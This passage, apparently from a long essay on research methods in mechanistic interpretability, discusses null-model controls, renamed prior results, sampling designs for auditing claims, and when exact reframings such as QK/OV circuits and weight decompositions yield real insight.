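A test on new words supports this. For each of 593 noun concepts, the team estimated a vector from 70 per cent of the words and scored the rest against it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for others. The remaining words scored near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 with shuffled ones. Related categories, such as mammals and birds, had similar vectors only in the real data.

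The critics called the new shuffling controls "much better" but still had doubts about using such vectors to steer models. The evidence for learned structure covers only the last layer, because the whitening method does not work for the middle layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this kind of geometry to which words appear together in text, much as Karkada and colleagues did for the months.

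### Old results under new names

A renamed result can pass every control described so far, because the mistake is about who found it first. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that mechanistic interpretability often reinvents methods from older research. Language-processing researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016, using probes, attention patterns and individual neurons. The newer community came largely from AI safety and computer vision, and until mid-2023 it published mostly on forums and blogs. Popular guides to the field often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

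A widely used guide credited activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to a 2022 paper, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Forgetting earlier research can also do harm. By 2018 and 2019, researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and had begun to develop better baselines, yet researchers using sparse autoencoders later needed much the same warning.

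Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued in a 2023 series of forum posts that interpretability researchers in AI safety worked in isolation and sometimes renamed existing ideas. One example was superposition, which overlaps with older research on disentanglement, the attempt to give each factor in the data its own part of a representation. The overlap is only partial, because disentanglement usually assumes enough dimensions for every factor, while superposition concerns what happens when there are too few.

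There are other replies to the charge. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that their conceptual points were new. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves accept that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies, because it explained how pairs of heads interact instead of describing heads one by one. They also say that circuit analysis was new in computer vision, where it began. Much of their evidence for the complaints is short social media posts by established researchers, which show that these researchers are frustrated but not how often the frustration is justified.

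### How to make a real count

People noticed the cases above because they were disputed, so those cases cannot show how often reframings are mistaken for discoveries. Estimating that rate requires a random sample. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how papers report comparisons scored by language models, is a good template. It fixed five search queries in advance, collected 628 papers, and drew 320 of them at random. For interpretability, the searches should start in 2021 and include forum posts and company websites, since much early work appeared only there. The sample should also represent each year and type of method in proportion to its share of the work collected.

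Joshi and colleagues' sample of 50 papers gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 63 per cent. Narrowing that to five points on either side of the estimate would take about 180 papers, if claims cluster within papers to a similar degree.

Coders would first have to agree on what counts as a claim, which is difficult. In *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open models, two coders listed claims separately. Their lists had 51 claims in common, and another 53 claims appeared on only one list. Interpretability coders should therefore agree on a list of claims before classifying any of them, and quote the sentence that supports each decision. They should also code the abstract, the body and later citations separately. Otherwise, Razzhigaev and colleagues' paper would be hard to classify, because it contains both the misleading headline and the correction.

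Each error then needs its own question and its own check.

| Error | Question for the coders | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity reported as a finding | Does the result follow from the equations or the definitions? | Try to derive it, then look for a counterexample in random weights |
| Random default reported as learned | Did the authors compare with a suitable null model? | Repeat the analysis on several re-initialised networks and with shuffled labels |
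| Possibility reported as a fact | Does the evidence come from trained models? | Look for the mechanism in trained models and intervene on it |
| Old result renamed | Did anyone report the same result under another name? | Ask specialists in neighbouring fields to search earlier work, without showing them the paper's terms |

Running every control for 180 papers would be expensive, so researchers could code all the papers and rerun experiments for a random sample. Automation may help. *Mechanist* (2026) tested three AI systems on reproducing 16 recent interpretability papers and scored them partly on whether their experiments had appropriate controls. Most teams still couldn't rerun experiments on closed models.

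The count should also record how much of each effect the control reproduces, instead of a yes or no. Park and colleagues' right angles appeared in shuffled data when the word lists overlapped completely, but not otherwise. A coder who had to label the whole result "learned" or "default" would get half of it wrong.

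## What is a reframing worth if it holds for every network?

A reframing adds no facts about a trained network, but it can let us answer a question with less information or point to a quantity worth measuring. Its value therefore depends on the empirical results it leads to. For example, describing heads by their QK and OV circuits led to an explanation for a type of error in one-layer models and a count of the heads in those models that copy tokens.

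### Same facts, different understanding

On the deflationary view, an equivalent rewriting is at best a convenience. If two descriptions agree for every setting of the weights, neither can be true of a trained model and false of a random one, so we learn nothing about training by choosing between them. A rewriting can also make a network look more complicated, as with Turner and colleagues' virtual weights, which far outnumbered the model's parameters.

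Philosophers of science have a similar debate about physics. Kareem Khalifa argues that a good account of scientific explanation covers everything philosophically important about understanding why something happens. On that view, two formulations that give the same explanation should give the same understanding. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, accepts that equivalent formulations describe the same world and give the same explanations, but argues that a reformulation changes our understanding when it changes what we need to know, or what is enough to know, to present an explanation.

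One of Hunt's examples is classical mechanics, which physicists can write in terms of positions and velocities (the Lagrangian form) or positions and momenta (the Hamiltonian form). When a planet orbits a star, its angular momentum is constant, but its angular speed rises as it approaches the star. In the Hamiltonian form, we can therefore replace the angular momentum with a fixed number and solve only for the planet's distance from the star, whereas the Lagrangian form still has the changing angular speed as a variable. Writing "V" for "5" throughout a calculation changes nothing that we need to know, so Hunt counts it as a trivial change of notation. Hunt admits that the boundary between trivial and significant reformulations is hard to draw precisely, and relies on clear cases.

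The QK and OV description of an attention head passes Hunt's test, whereas numbering the heads from one instead of zero would fail it. A head has four weight matrices, but two products of them determine what it does. Someone who looked for meaning in the separate entries of $W_V$ would be studying numbers that can change without affecting the head.

An exact description is not necessarily useful. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the complete record of the computation that produced a network's output, which they call the straightforward explanation. This record is accurate and falsifiable, and is even a formal proof that the network gives that output. They still reject it as a good explanation because it is as complicated as the network, predicts nothing new, and is easy to vary, since small changes to single weights usually make little difference. They consider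 simplicity, success with new predictions, and being hard to vary the most important virtues when choosing between explanations.

### Skip-trigram bugs

The best example of a reframing that led to a prediction is the error with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" described earlier. Take an earlier token $a$, a current token $b$ and a possible next token $c$. In a one-layer model without an MLP, Elhage and colleagues write a head's effect in the form

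$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c).$$

Here $f_1$ is how strongly the head attends from $b$ to $a$, and $f_2$ is how much the OV circuit adds to the logit of $c$ per unit of attention to $a$. $f_1$ also depends on the rest of the text, but never on $c$.

Suppose a head attends from "in" to "keep" with weight 0.5 and from "at" to "keep" with weight 0.4. For each unit of attention to "keep", its OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay".

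| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The head raises the two real phrases by 2.0 and 1.2, but it also raises "keep … in bay" by 1.5 and "keep … at mind" by 1.6. Attention weights are positive, so a head that raises both real phrases must raise both wrong ones.

The head can't even favour the right word in both cases. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and this head raises the logit for "mind" more than the logit for "bay", by 0.5 after "in" and by 0.4 after "at". A head that favours "mind" when it attends to "keep" does so whatever the current token is. The bigram table could correct this, or the model could use two heads, one that attends to "keep" mainly from "in" and promotes "mind", and another that attends to it mainly from "at" and promotes "bay". But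 a small model has few heads, and Elhage and colleagues think accepting the error is probably a good trade overall.

The constraint holds for random weights too, but training could have assigned conflicting phrases to different heads. Elhage and colleagues looked through the largest entries in the QK and OV tables of trained models and found that the errors were very common, although they describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked. They did not measure how much the errors raise the loss, or check whether they persist in larger models, where other components might partly hide them. This is good evidence that trained heads run into the constraint, but it doesn't show how often the model's final predictions are wrong as a result.

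Testing the model on the right phrases might also have revealed these errors, as a deflationist could point out, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible triples. For each head, the factored form replaces them with two tables of 2.5 billion entries each, which is 25,000 times fewer numbers. It also explains why the errors come in pairs.

Even so, nobody can read 5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but it involves far too much detail for a person to keep in mind.

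### Knowing what to measure

The same reframing gave Elhage and colleagues a way to test for copying. A head's full OV circuit is the matrix

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

The entry of $M$ in row $c$ and column $a$ is how much full attention to token $a$ adds to the logit of token $c$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, a group of plural words might make one another more likely.

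Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. But $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any matrices $A$ and $B$ whose shapes allow both products. The eigenvalues of $M$ are therefore those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64, plus many zeros.

Elhage and colleagues expected a random matrix to have balanced positive and negative eigenvalues because of known results about Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent and normally distributed. The OV circuits of randomly initialised models showed a similar pattern. Symmetry also supports the comparison, because reversing the sign of $W_O$ reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, and random initialisation makes $W_O$ and $-W_O$ equally likely. Positive and negative eigenvalues should therefore be equally common on average, even if the embeddings are trained and only the head is random.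 The 10 of 12 heads that the team counted as copying were skewed towards positive eigenvalues.

Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that a head copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. But the second column shows that attending to the second token adds 3 to the first token's logit and subtracts 1 from the second token's logit. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 3 here. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

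Elhage and colleagues call the statistic strong evidence but not "dispositive proof" of copying. They also looked at the diagonal entries and suggested counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures supported the same conclusion, as did reading the tables. Copying also has no settled definition, which is a harder problem. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This is copying in a meaningful sense, even though no single token is repeated.

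They later applied the same statistic to induction heads. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong connection to a previous-token head, so they asked whether the test was circular. The composition score measures only the size of a connection, so a strong connection could have had mostly negative eigenvalues. Finding positive eigenvalues was therefore real evidence for the proposed mechanism.

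### Many exact decompositions

A network has many exact decompositions, and exactness gives no reason to prefer one over another. For instance, we can split the same matrix in two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

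Both splits give the right output for every input. If the inputs are always $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, the first split needs only one of its parts at a time, while the second always needs both. If the inputs are always $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, the reverse is true. Which split is more useful therefore depends on the data as well as the matrix.

The sum over attention heads is one such decomposition. It follows from the architecture, but a trained model's computations need not divide by head. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network's parameters form a single long vector with no obvious division into parts. Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each with one reading direction and one writing direction. The pieces it finds in attention layers typically span several heads.

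Exactness is also easy to achieve. Any decomposition, however poor, becomes exact if we add the difference between the original weights and the sum of its pieces as one more piece. Bushnaq and colleagues include such a leftover piece for each matrix, much as Turner and colleagues added back their transcoder's error.

Comparing activations doesn't settle the choice either. In their other paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Exact rewritings of the same layers reproduce the same activations, so they all meet both standards.

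Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) studies how attention layers store a database of facts. When the layer's rank exceeds that of the database, infinitely many circuit settings can store it. Many of these are probably very hard to interpret, because they spread one part of the database over several heads and the embedding. A simple circuit that gives the right facts may therefore not be the one a trained model uses.

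### Choosing between them

Sparsity is the most common criterion for choosing between exact decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues train their pieces so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input. The choice then depends on the data, as the two splits above show.

But sparsity is only one measure of simplicity, and other measures can rank decompositions differently. Suppose one decomposition has a million features with 10 active at a time, and another has 1,000 features with 12 active. The first is sparser, but it takes about 178 bits to specify which features are active, compared with 91 bits for the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features helped avoid splitting one feature into many narrower ones. They also note that a shorter description isn't always easier to understand, since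 a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

Interventions provide a stronger test. Adding two pieces, $P$ and $-P$, to any exact decomposition leaves the total unchanged, and removing both does no harm. Removing only one changes the network's weights by $\pm P$, which could ruin its output. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by requiring the model to keep working when they remove unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly. During training, they search for the combinations that do the most damage instead of relying on random ones.

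They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit the weights by hand and change the model's predictions about emotion. They call this a proof of concept, and it covers one small model. Even a decomposition that passes every test is only a strong candidate for the network's true mechanisms, and they acknowledge that one must first assume larger networks have such mechanisms.

Compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising, test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers turn the explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value, then check how close that value is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof needs. Running the model on every input gives the closest value but takes the most computation. A good explanation reduces the computation without lowering the proven value much. One exact rewriting can therefore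 be more useful than another if it allows a shorter proof. As of 2025, nobody knew how to get informative results this way for much larger models.

Finally, researchers can check whether a pattern found with one decomposition appears in other models, though attempts have had mixed results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams whose explanations of the same model seemed valid but contradicted each other. Unlike exact rewritings, contradictory explanations cannot both be right. Elhage and colleagues had more success with induction heads, finding many in large language models, built mainly from the same connection to a previous-token head. The QK and OV description applied to those models automatically because they use the same kind of attention head, but the team still had to look for the induction heads.
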